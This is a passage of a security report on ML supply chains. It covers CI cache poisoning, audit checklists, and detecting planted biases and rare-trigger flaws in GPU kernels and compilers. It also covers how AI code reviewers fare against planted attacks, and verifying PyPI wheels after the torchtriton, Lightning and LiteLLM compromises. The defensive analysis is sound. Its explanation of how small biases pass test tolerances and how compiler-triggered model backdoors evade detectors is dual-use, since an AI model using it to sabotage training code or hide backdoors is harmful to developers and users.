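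Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* describes an attack route much like the one at Ultralytics. A workflow with the pull_request_target trigger let outside code write files to a cache, and the release workflow later reused them. The malicious code took the release job's short-lived credential while the job was running. The attackers never changed the release workflow. According to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*, an outside researcher noticed the malicious packages within 20 minutes.

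Short-lived credentials would have prevented the later Ultralytics uploads, because the old token would have expired. They do little against an attacker who is already inside the release job. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* reports that the malware in the TanStack packages could produce valid provenance attestations. TanStack's own build system had produced the packages, so an attestation naming it would have been accurate.

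This attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The repositories those employees could open contained the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS and iOS. OpenAI replaced the certificates, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps. After the Axios incident, the company had begun rolling out a setting that blocks packages until they reach a minimum age, but the two devices hadn't yet received it. When a developer says it has such a control, it is worth asking what share of its machines have it.

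GitHub fixed part of the underlying problem on 26 June 2026, about 18 months after the Ultralytics attack. Workflows started by untrusted triggers can still read the main copy's cache but can no longer write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Most projects don't need to do anything to get the change. It doesn't protect projects that use other CI services, as LiteLLM did, or guard against files left on a self-hosted runner that nobody wipes.

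It also doesn't help anyone investigate an old attack. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's audit log covers some cache deletions but has no documented entry for saving files to a cache. To find out whether someone tampered with its cache before June, a project would have to check other records, such as the logs of individual jobs.

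### Who operates PyTorch's CI machines

Several of the PyTorch Foundation's member companies supply engineers and hardware for PyTorch's CI. Some of this is unavoidable, since a project needs AMD's chips to test its code on them. In 2023, the machines that Khan and Stawinski gained access to already included one with AMD's name in its label.

The arrangement requires the project to trust more people, because whoever administers a machine can usually read the credentials its jobs use and change what those jobs build. A machine that only runs tests doesn't need release credentials, so the safest division would let chip makers operate test machines while a small, named group operates the machines that build releases. PyTorch's maintainers should be able to say whether they divide the machines this way, and who administers the Amazon account that the release scripts use.

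### An audit list, in order

A free program called zizmor can do part of the audit by searching workflow files for risky settings. Woodruff wrote it, PyPI recommends it, and Trail of Bits tested it on 41,253 real workflows. But many important settings aren't in those files. zizmor can't check a repository's default token permissions or whether a credential requires a reviewer's approval, according to a longform.social post about a May 2026 scan of the projects behind PyPI packages. About 20% of the repository links failed in that scan, so those packages may have no public workflow to check, even though people could still install them.

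The first checks in the list below limit the damage when another control fails. A developer should apply the list to its own CI as well as to each upstream project, because both of OpenAI's incidents began on OpenAI's own machines.

1. List every credential that can publish a release or change the main copy, and every job and machine that can read it. Jobs that run outsiders' code should not appear anywhere on this list, and neither should scanners or other tools that don't publish anything.
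2. Find out who operates each self-hosted runner, whether the project wipes it after every job, and what else is on its network. If it runs outsiders' code and keeps its contents, treat every credential that passes through it as exposed.
3. Check how the release job gets its files. It should build from an empty cache and install dependencies at exact versions with matching checksums.
4. Search the workflows for pull_request_target and similar triggers. None of them should run an outsider's code, or put an outsider's text, such as the title of a pull request, into a command.
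5. Ask for the approval setting. It should cover everyone without write permission, including people with earlier contributions, and apply to one exact commit.
6. Check the default token permissions. If they allow writing, ask which jobs need it and limit the rest to reading.
7. Look at every third-party action and confirm that the workflow uses a full commit hash. Then look inside the action, because it may call others by label.
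8. Ask how the project publishes. Short-lived credentials are better than stored tokens, and a second person should have to approve each release outside the workflow itself. Any stored token that the project no longer uses should go.
9. Find out who receives security reports and how quickly they can cancel every credential at once. Ask for the date of the last rehearsal, and how they made sure that they hadn't missed one.

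## Reviewing numerical and GPU kernel code for hidden malicious changes

Secure build machines don't help if a maintainer approves a malicious change and the project releases it normally. Numerical code is especially hard to review for such changes because two correct kernels can give slightly different answers. Reviewers need a way to tell harmless differences from harmful ones.

### Why correct kernels disagree

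Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Both orders are valid ways to compute the sum. BF16, a 16-bit format that many training runs use, keeps only two or three decimal digits, although kernels usually hold running totals in a more precise format.

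A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. That order can depend on the size of the input, on which kernel PyTorch's compiler picked, and sometimes on which threads finish first. Sums across several GPUs have the same problem. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, compares NCCL's ring algorithm, where the sum for each piece of data starts at a different GPU, with a kernel that always adds the GPUs' numbers in the same order. The two can give different results, though both would give the correct sum in exact arithmetic.

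Compilers introduce further differences by rewriting the calculation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example in which a compiler replaced

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2.

The two are mathematically equal, but computing them can give different results. They also ran three image-recognition models through three compilers, including PyTorch's, on a CPU and a GPU. The compiled models' outputs never matched the originals exactly, but the largest differences, which ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, were too small to change the models' answers on any of the 100 test images.

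A test of a kernel therefore can't demand an exact match. It has to accept any result within some tolerance of the expected one.

Reviewers cannot easily replace testing with reading the code. A fast kernel divides its work among thousands of threads, moves data between several kinds of memory and handles awkward sizes separately, so a one-line formula can take hundreds of lines of code. Few people can follow such code closely, and PyTorch is already short of reviewers. PyTorch's compiler writes kernels while the program is running, so usually no one reviews them. Outsiders can only test Nvidia's closed libraries, because they cannot see the source code.

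### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose rounding gives each output of a kernel a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and the test allows errors of up to 0.001 so that it doesn't fail at random. If a change makes every output too high by 0.00001, an output will fail only if its random error reaches 0.00099, or 9.9 standard deviations. In practice this never happens, so the altered kernel passes every comparison.

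Averaging exposes the bias, because random errors tend to cancel and a constant one doesn't. The average of n independent errors has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one error. For 2,500 outputs that is

0.0001 / √2,500 = 0.000002,

and the bias is five times as large. If there were no bias, an average that far from zero would turn up by chance in only about one test in 1.7 million. To detect a bias b at k standard errors, a tester needs

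n = (kσ / b)²

outputs, so a bias half as large would take 10,000. Either number is cheap for a GPU. But outputs of the same matrix multiplication share inputs, which means that their errors may not be independent. It is safer to take one output from each of 2,500 multiplications with fresh random inputs.

Finding a bias doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a long-standing failure of training with flash attention to rounding errors that are biased in one direction. These errors build up in the model's weights until training breaks down. A small change to the algorithm reduced the bias and prevented the failure.

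A constant bias can do more harm than a much larger random error because it accumulates faster. If the errors in the example added up over T training steps, the random part would grow in proportion to √T and the bias in proportion to T. After 100 steps, both would be about 0.001. After a million, the random part would be about 0.1 and the bias 10. Real training partly corrects these errors because each new gradient depends on the current weights, so this calculation is close to a worst case.

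Averaging is almost useless against a fault that appears only on rare inputs. If one input in a million triggers it, 2,500 random tests have a

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%

chance of including such an input. A 95% chance would take about three million tests. That is affordable for many kernels, but a deliberate condition could be much rarer than one in a million. Two 32-bit inputs alone have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and a kernel normally has many more than two inputs. For a condition that rare, the best hope is that a person reading the code notices it and asks what it is for.

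### How long accidental errors have gone unnoticed

There is little public evidence about people secretly altering a framework's arithmetic, so accidental errors are the best guide to how long such a change might go undetected.

In 2022, Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs with DeepSpeed. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in DeepSpeed's optimiser that affected layers that were copied in full on every GPU. The optimiser limited the size of these layers' gradients on the first GPU but not on the others, so copies that should have stayed identical drifted apart. The run didn't crash and the loss looked normal. The developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed another 9 to repair the damage.

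When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The usual charts would not have shown this growing damage.

Silent errors are also common in PyTorch's compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined 296 reports that PyTorch's team had marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), a compiled model gave wrong outputs without warning, and almost as many reports described compiler crashes. One of the silent bugs stopped the language model OLMo from converging during training.

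Li and colleagues then tried five existing tools that automatically generate tests for ML compilers. Together, the tools caught only 33.8% of the silent bugs in a benchmark, and none of those in the stage where the compiler works out which calculations a model's code contains. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to alter existing tests, found 23 more silent bugs in recent versions of the compiler. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

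Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) shows how a compiler bug can affect users of a leading AI model. Three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, and one was in XLA's compiler for TPUs. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and an operation called top-k selects the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate version of top-k, which may make mistakes about the least likely of the tokens it keeps, but under some conditions the bug made it drop the most likely token.

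The compiler bug was probably at least eight months old by then. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for another problem with dropped tokens, and it happened to hide this bug too. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

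Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company withdrew the faulty code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September but did not add Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), until 12 September. It later developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). The published test for the compiler bug printed its results without checking them.

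These faults affected finished models, but a training run on TPUs uses the same compiler. Willison (2025) points out in the blog post *Anthropic* that the sample code in the report also uses JAX. Anthropic was therefore exposed to both JAX and XLA, at least when serving Claude.

In all of these cases, somebody eventually found the error, and nobody had tried to hide it. A deliberate change could go undetected for longer, especially if its author knew which tests the project runs.

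### Research on deliberate flaws

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota began sending deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel to see whether its maintainers would notice. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a count of five patches from two false accounts. Three contained real bugs, and the maintainers accepted none of those, though not always because they had spotted the bug. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later confirmed that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

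Three patches are far too few to give a detection rate, but the clean-up shows that after discovering a dishonest contributor, a project may have to recheck years of work and may not know all of that person's accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Board had to arrange a second review of 435 commits connected with the university after the experiment became a public scandal in April 2021. Even then, the Board's list was incomplete. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) names one more email address, from which a visiting student had sent four patches.

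Assessors should get the maintainers' agreement before testing a project's reviewers with planted flaws. After the Minnesota affair, the Board recommended a guide to best practices, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

Even an ML compiler that nobody has tampered with could activate a hidden flaw in a model. Chen and colleagues tested this by preparing six models with a backdoor, so that a secret pattern in the input would make them misbehave. Before compilation, the pattern had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the pattern worked every time, while the models behaved normally on other inputs. The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found patterns that changed the compiled model's answer, although nobody was known to have planted them.

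In the planted cases, the attacker controlled the model, not the compiler. The experiments also used finished models, so they aren't evidence that someone could sabotage a training run this way. They matter for testing because a very small numerical difference can decide a model's answer when two options are nearly tied, and random tests rarely include such ties. Testing only the uncompiled version of a model is also a mistake, because the compiled version is the one that runs.

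### A review procedure

No single method deals with all three of constant biases, rare conditions and compiler flaws. A sensible project would combine several methods and apply them first to the kernels that run at every training step, such as matrix multiplication, attention and the optimiser's update.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second review by a kernel specialist | Conditions, constants and special cases that have no good explanation | A harmful change that looks like a reasonable optimisation |
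| Comparison with a simple version in higher precision | Wrong formulas and, with averaging, small constant biases | Faults on inputs that nobody tested |
| Random and property-based tests | Errors at unusual sizes, settings and values | Conditions too rare to occur by chance |
| A second compiler or chip | Flaws in one compiler or one maker's libraries | Flaws in code that both versions share |
| Repeatable runs | Unexplained changes between versions or machines | A fault that is present in both runs |
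| Monitoring during training | Faults that appear only at full scale or on real data | Small errors that are the same on every chip |

**The second reviewer** should know the type of chip the code targets and should not have helped write the change. The most useful question is why each special case exists. If a branch handles odd matrix sizes, for example, the change's author should be able to point to a test that runs it and a measurement of the speedup. Changes to a test's tolerance need the same attention, since a looser tolerance can hide an error the old one would have caught. They should go into a separate pull request with their own justification.

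The reference version should be as simple as possible. A few lines that compute the formula in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU will run slowly, but almost any programmer can check them. Someone other than the kernel's author should write them. The project can then record each kernel's average error against the reference and track how it changes between versions. Some legitimate kernels have always had a slight bias, so only a new or growing bias needs an explanation. Averaging the errors separately for large and small outputs helps, in case errors in opposite directions cancel.

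**Property-based tests** generate many inputs and check a rule that should hold for all of them, so they don't need a reference version. For example, doubling every number in one matrix should double every number in the product, and the probabilities that attention calculates should add up to about 1. The inputs should include zeros, infinities, extreme values and awkward sizes, because Li and colleagues found that such edge cases triggered many of the compiler's silent bugs. A wrong kernel can still pass a test, as when its output is always 1% too high but satisfies the doubling rule.

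Coverage tools record which lines of code the tests have run, so they give some protection against malicious code that runs only under rare conditions. If millions of random tests never reach a branch, a specialist should find out what it is for. Coverage is harder to measure on a GPU than on a CPU, so an assessor should ask whether the project measures it for kernels.

**A second compiler** is sometimes easy to arrange. PyTorch can run a model with or without its compiler, so a developer can compare the two sets of outputs. The comparison works only if the test inputs trigger the bug, and the five tools Li and colleagues tried often failed to do this. Comparing whole models is also too crude. Anthropic served Claude on three makers' chips and held them to the same standard, but a fault on one of them still reached users. Comparing individual operations is better because later calculations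 can't mask a mistake.

**Repeatable runs** require the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, which usually makes them somewhat slower. Two runs of the same code on the same kind of machine should then match to the last digit. Repeating a whole frontier run would be far too expensive, but repeating a few hundred steps isn't. This is a strong check on pull requests meant only to tidy the code, because the results shouldn't change. It is less helpful for a faster kernel, which can legitimately change the rounding and needs the averaging test instead.

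Repeatable runs also help engineers tell faulty code from faulty chips, because a faulty chip's results tend to differ from those of other chips doing the same work, whereas faulty code can give the same wrong answer everywhere. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study on Amazon's research site, ran the same fixed workloads on healthy machines and on machines whose chips sometimes corrupted data without warning. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes how the AI company Adept traced strange errors in its large training runs to faulty machines.

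How well **monitoring during training** works depends heavily on what the developer monitors. Jiang and colleagues tested several detectors on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced. Detectors based on overall signals such as loss and accuracy caught two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck, the researchers' own tool, caught 18, each within one training step of the error taking effect. It uses example programs to infer rules such as "copies of the same weights should match on every GPU", then checks those rules throughout the run. A difference of 0.00000001 in a single number triggers an alert, so TrainCheck would have caught the BLOOM bug almost immediately.

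TrainCheck missed one error that made training stop too early and another that corrupted saved checkpoints. It would probably do worse against a deliberate change. Its rule that copies of the model must match wouldn't expose a wrong sum from NCCL, because every copy would receive the same wrong result. If the example programs it learns from ran on a framework that already contained the flaw, TrainCheck could also learn the faulty behaviour as normal.

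### How well AI reviewers find planted flaws

AI reviewers are an obvious way to make up for the shortage of specialists, and researchers have begun to test them on planted flaws. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six AI review systems on 208 planted attacks. When one pull request contained the whole attack, the systems caught between 42% and 79%. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the most.

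Wang and colleagues mixed attacks with 24 harmless pull requests and tested three AI review systems that all used the same model. The systems caught 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed everything together. A project should therefore have its AI check each change separately and not rely on one pass over a whole release. Access to the project's history also raised the detection rate by 4 to 11 percentage points.

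In one case in *PRWeaver*, an AI reviewer described both harmful edits correctly but did not flag them because it took them for deliberate compromises between security and convenience. The same mistake would be easy to make with kernels, where programmers often give up some precision for speed. But all of the attacks in *PRWeaver* were on web software, and detection rates for kernels could be quite different.

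*Research sabotage in ML codebases* is closer to the problem of reviewing numerical code. It describes a benchmark of nine machine learning research projects, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions, altered to change the main result. The best AI auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The auditor's first suggested repair was right in 42% of the sabotaged projects. People with two hours and AI help did slightly worse, at 0.68 and 38%.

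The auditors were much better at finding errors in code or mathematics than at spotting harmful choices of data or settings. When Gemini could suggest five repairs, it found almost all the logic errors. That is encouraging for kernel review, although a bias hidden in rounding may look more like a questionable choice than a plain mistake. Odd code in honest projects also made most of the auditors too suspicious.

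An AI reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) distinguishes between correctly judging a pull request unsafe and identifying the flaw that makes it unsafe. If a reviewer rejects a change over an unrelated detail, the contributor can fix that detail and resubmit the change with the real flaw still in it. The study's tool, PRGuard, looks for the flaw itself, and it helped the researchers confirm 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five real projects.

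Developers have since replaced the models in *PRWeaver* and the sabotage benchmark with stronger ones, which probably find more. But an incident in November 2026 shows the risk of relying on that improvement. An attacker used a stolen credential to change automated workflows at Todoist, a to-do list app, then downloaded data from about three million accounts. Faisal (2026), in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, reports that the company's AI reviewer had treated the attacker's pull requests as normal. Todoist's chief executive said that the reviewer ran on some of the best models available and that a junior developer would have raised the alarm. This single failure doesn't show how many bad changes the reviewer had stopped before.

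Even a good AI reviewer can add to people's work. If it wrongly flagged 5% of commits, an invented but plausible rate, people would have to check about 150 false alarms among the 2,995 commits in PyTorch 2.14.

For now, an AI reviewer is most useful as an extra reader whose warnings a person has to answer. Its approval shouldn't count toward the approvals required for a merge. PyTorch's planned version of RADAR, which would approve low-risk changes automatically, shouldn't cover changes to kernels or their test tolerances until someone has tested it on planted numerical flaws. An assessor should ask for the results, including the share of flaws it caught and the number of harmless changes it flagged.

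## Verifying released packages and their provenance

Reviewers approve source code, but most people install a wheel that a machine built from it. A wheel can contain a file that isn't in the public source, like the backdoor trigger in the xz archive. It can also bring in a dependency that the maintainers never chose, as happened to PyTorch in 2022.

### Who can publish a PyTorch release

When someone tags a release candidate on PyTorch's release branch, the build machines produce wheels, which go to a test area on the project's download site. If the candidate passes testing, someone runs scripts that copy the files to the site's stable area and upload the default versions to PyPI.

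| Stage | Who could introduce a malicious change | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Release branch | Anyone who can approve or merge a fix there | Comparing the branch with the main copy |
| Version tag | Anyone who can create a tag | Checking that the tag points to the commit the release managers chose |
| Build machines | Their administrators, and whoever controls the container images they use | Rebuilding the wheel somewhere else |
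| PyTorch's download site | Anyone who can write to its Amazon storage or control its delivery network | A hash that the developer recorded elsewhere |
| PyPI | Anyone with a publishing token or an owner's account | An attestation, or a comparison with PyTorch's own copy |

PyTorch named three release managers for version 2.14, but the number of people who could publish a file is probably larger. An assessor should ask for the names of the people each row covers.

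The same PyTorch release can have different hashes on PyPI and on PyTorch's own site, because PyPI doesn't accept the suffixes, such as "+cu126", that PyTorch's site uses to mark CUDA versions. A developer should therefore compare a wheel only with a hash from the site it came from.

### Hashes, attestations and rebuilds

PyPI uses SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a wheel matches the hash that a developer recorded last month, the file hasn't changed since then, but it could already have been malicious when the developer recorded the hash.

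A version number is weaker evidence than a hash because one release contains many files, for different chips and versions of Python. PyPI used to let a project add files to a release years after publishing it, so someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a long-trusted version. It now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, knows of no case of anyone exploiting this gap. PyPI also warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording installed packages, saves their versions without their hashes.

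Trusted Publishing uses short-lived credentials, so there is no stored token to steal. It also lets the release workflow attach a provenance attestation. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa gives an example from torchmetrics, a library for measuring model performance. The attestation for version 1.9.0 ties the wheel to one commit and one workflow, and a public log records the signature. An attacker who uploaded a file from a laptop using a maintainer's stolen password couldn't produce this attestation, but one who controlled the workflow could, which is how TanStack's malware got valid attestations.

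SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for grading how far to trust such statements. Its build levels are cumulative:

- Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, so a developer can't simply write one on a laptop.
- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps.

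Even at level 3, a build service will faithfully build and sign malicious source code.

A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. Reproducible builds are the best check on a build machine because any outsider can rebuild the wheel and compare hashes. But timestamps, file order and small differences between compilers can all prevent a match. And if everyone who rebuilds the wheel uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same malicious file.

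### What PyTorch, JAX, Triton and Nvidia offer

PyPI lists a SHA-256 hash for every file it hosts, including these projects' wheels. Attestations take more checking because they belong to individual files, and a project can start or stop producing them with any release. Costa describes a quick test using the provenance URL that PyPI has for each file. The URL returns HTTP status 200 if the file has an attestation and 404 if it doesn't.

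PyTorch's instructions for version 2.6 required the person running the release scripts to have access to PyPI, which suggests that the upload used stored credentials. PyPI accepts attestations only through Trusted Publishing, so the 2.6 wheels probably have none. According to PyPI, Trusted Publishing works with GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. A company that builds packages on private systems would have to move at least the upload to one of those services, and the attestation might then contain little information about the private build.

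| Packages | Hash on PyPI | Attestation | Can an outsider rebuild them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Yes | Unlikely for version 2.6; query later files individually | Yes, but an exact match would need PyTorch's exact tools |
| JAX | Yes | Query each file | Yes for JAX and XLA; no for libtpu |
| Triton | Yes | Query each file | Yes, with the same difficulty as PyTorch |
| Nvidia's libraries | Yes | Query each file; the signatures on Nvidia's Linux packages don't cover its wheels | NCCL yes; cuBLAS and cuDNN no |

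PyPI doesn't require projects to state a SLSA level. An assessor should ask each project which level it meets and who checked.

### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch's nightly builds are daily test versions of the newest code. In 2022 the Linux builds required torchtriton, PyTorch's copy of Triton. PyTorch distributed this package from its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI, where someone else registered it and uploaded a malicious package.

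When people installed a PyTorch nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, pip looked for torchtriton on both PyPI and PyTorch's own site. According to PyTorch (2022), pip gave PyPI precedence and so installed the package a stranger had uploaded there. PyTorch's source code and its own copy of torchtriton were both clean, so reviewing either would not have revealed the problem.

The malicious package collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, along with SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses. Its code ran only when something imported Triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed the package may not have had their data stolen. PyTorch's stable releases weren't affected.

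The dangerous period ran from 25 to 30 December. PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on the 30th, so detection may have taken more than five days, and the Christmas holiday probably slowed it. The uploader later said that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but anyone whose SSH key had been taken could not safely rely on that.

PyTorch removed the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder for the new name on PyPI. This fixed the problem for one package, but any company that installs private packages alongside public ones can make the same mistake. The safest remedy is to tell the installer which site to use for each package. A recorded hash would also have worked, because pip would have rejected the stranger's file when its hash didn't match.

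### Lightning, 30 April 2026

Lightning AI publishes its training library under two names on PyPI, lightning and pytorch-lightning, and the attack affected only lightning. Version 2.6.2 was overdue when it appeared there. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that a maintainer had tagged it on 19 March but the publishing step had failed, and that a user had asked on 20 April why it was missing. Anyone waiting for the release had little reason to be suspicious when it arrived.

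The wheel contained the real library, so training scripts still worked. Importing it also started a hidden background process that looked for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials. Plate (2026), in *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave*, gives these times for the security company Endor Labs' detection, all in UTC:

- 12:45: Version 2.6.2 appeared on PyPI.
- 12:50: Endor Labs flagged it as malicious.
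- 12:52: Version 2.6.3 appeared, with the malware's progress messages removed.
- 13:01: Endor Labs flagged version 2.6.3.
- About 15:00: PyPI quarantined the package, so that people could no longer install it.

Other accounts differ slightly. Hopper (2026) reports that the security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload, and Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* gives the time between the two releases as 13 minutes instead of seven. Whichever figures are right, scanners found the malware long before PyPI stopped distributing it. Version 2.6.2 was available for about two and a quarter hours.

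Reaching the maintainers took up part of that time. A user posted the first warning on GitHub at 13:14, and pl-ghost, an account that normally did automated chores for the project, closed it 13 minutes later. The account then closed three more warnings, two of them within about 80 seconds, according to Snyk. A maintainer replied at 14:12, almost an hour after the first warning. Someone had probably stolen the bot's credentials, so a project needs a way to receive security reports that doesn't depend on its GitHub accounts.

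*PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, reproduced Lightning AI's advisory on 29 June. By then the company had replaced the credentials for its release process, but the advisory still gave no root cause.

Costa found that the uploader of the malicious wheels used Python 3.14.3, whereas the legitimate January release came from a machine with Python 3.9.25. The normal workflow publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but this time only lightning got new versions. There was also no tag for 2.6.3. This suggests that the attackers uploaded the wheels directly with valid credentials. Snyk thinks they used the long-lived PyPI token stored in the project's release workflow. That is the simplest explanation, but Costa points out that the evidence also fits a hijacked account or computer.

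An attestation check would not have distinguished the malicious wheels from the clean version 2.6.1, because neither had an attestation. If Lightning AI had published attestations for every earlier release, a wheel without one would have stood out.

It is hard to tell how many people installed the malware. Snyk gives an average of 311,027 downloads a day, which comes to

311,027 × 2.25 / 24 ≈ 29,000

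in the time that version 2.6.2 was up. If 40% to 50% of those fetched the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM in March, there were roughly 12,000 to 15,000 malicious downloads. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, quotes Microsoft as seeing activity on only a small number of devices. Both could be right, since many downloads go to short-lived test machines that Microsoft doesn't monitor.

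The machine-readable part of the OSV entry lists only version 2.6.3 of pytorch-lightning, a package that Snyk found to be unaffected. An automated scanner that used this entry alone would have missed both malicious versions of lightning.

### How quickly people catch malicious releases

LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 came on 21 October, with version 1.107.0. It is a harder case for provenance checks because, according to LiteLLM, the project's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious package. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the release to three stolen GitHub tokens. Publishing normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to release fixes faster, so the stolen tokens were enough to publish the package.

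According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), the attacker also pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Someone who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted the package. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived signing credentials. This makes theft harder but wouldn't have stopped an attacker who already controlled the pipeline.

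| Malicious release | Time to first known detection or report | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to about five days | Up to about five days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Lightning 2.6.2, April 2026 | 5 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 27 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

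In March, the campaign that compromised LiteLLM also compromised the Telnyx package, a library for a phone and messaging service. The detection times aren't strictly comparable, because some mark when a company's scanner flagged the release and others when it was reported to PyPI. All five releases stole credentials, which scanners are designed to detect. A wheel that slightly altered a matrix multiplication could stay on PyPI far longer.

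Attackers can publish replacements quickly too, as they did with Lightning and, in November, with Microsoft's Agent Framework. During an attack, blocking every version newer than the last known good one is therefore safer than blocking a single version number.

### Checking one wheel

Suppose a developer wants to move a training container to a new PyTorch wheel from PyPI. An engineer could check it as follows, on a machine with no valuable credentials:

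1. Write down the exact filename and the site it should come from. If the installer could take the same package name from another site, fix the configuration before going on.
2. Look for a matching tag and release announcement in the public project. If either is missing, don't install the wheel, and contact the maintainers through a security address instead of a GitHub issue. Lightning 2.6.3 would have failed this check, but the tag for 2.6.2 was genuine.
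3. Download the wheel without installing it, and compare its hash with the one on PyPI. If they differ, delete the file and download it again over another connection. If they still differ, report it. Never fix the mismatch by recording the new hash.
4. Query PyPI for an attestation. If there is one, verify the signature and check that the repository, workflow and commit are the expected ones, since the code 200 shows only that an attestation exists. If there isn't one but earlier releases had them, stop. If the project has never used them, record the wheel's origin as unproven and rely more on the remaining checks.
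5. Compare the wheel with the previous version. Every new file should have a counterpart in the source or an explanation from the build process. A sudden change in build tools is a reason to ask questions, though it is often harmless. Compiled files need a rebuild, or at least the numerical tests described earlier.
6. List the wheel's dependencies, including Triton and Nvidia's packages, and repeat the checks for each. If one is new, find out why PyTorch needs it.
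7. Install everything on an isolated machine, import it and run a short training job. If it tries to contact an unfamiliar address, stop, keep the machine for investigation and replace any credential it could reach.
8. Copy the approved files to an internal mirror and record their hashes. If a training machine later refuses a file because its hash doesn't match, investigate before letting the job start.

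Verifying the first wheel could take a day or more, mainly because of its dependencies. Later upgrades should be quicker, since many files won't have changed. A wheel that passes every step could still contain a malicious change that PyTorch's reviewers approved.

### Choosing how to install

Installing the newest version straight from PyPI takes almost no effort and brings in security fixes as soon as they are published, but it does the same for malicious releases. That risk may be acceptable on a laptop with no important credentials, but a training cluster usually has access to model weights and cloud accounts.

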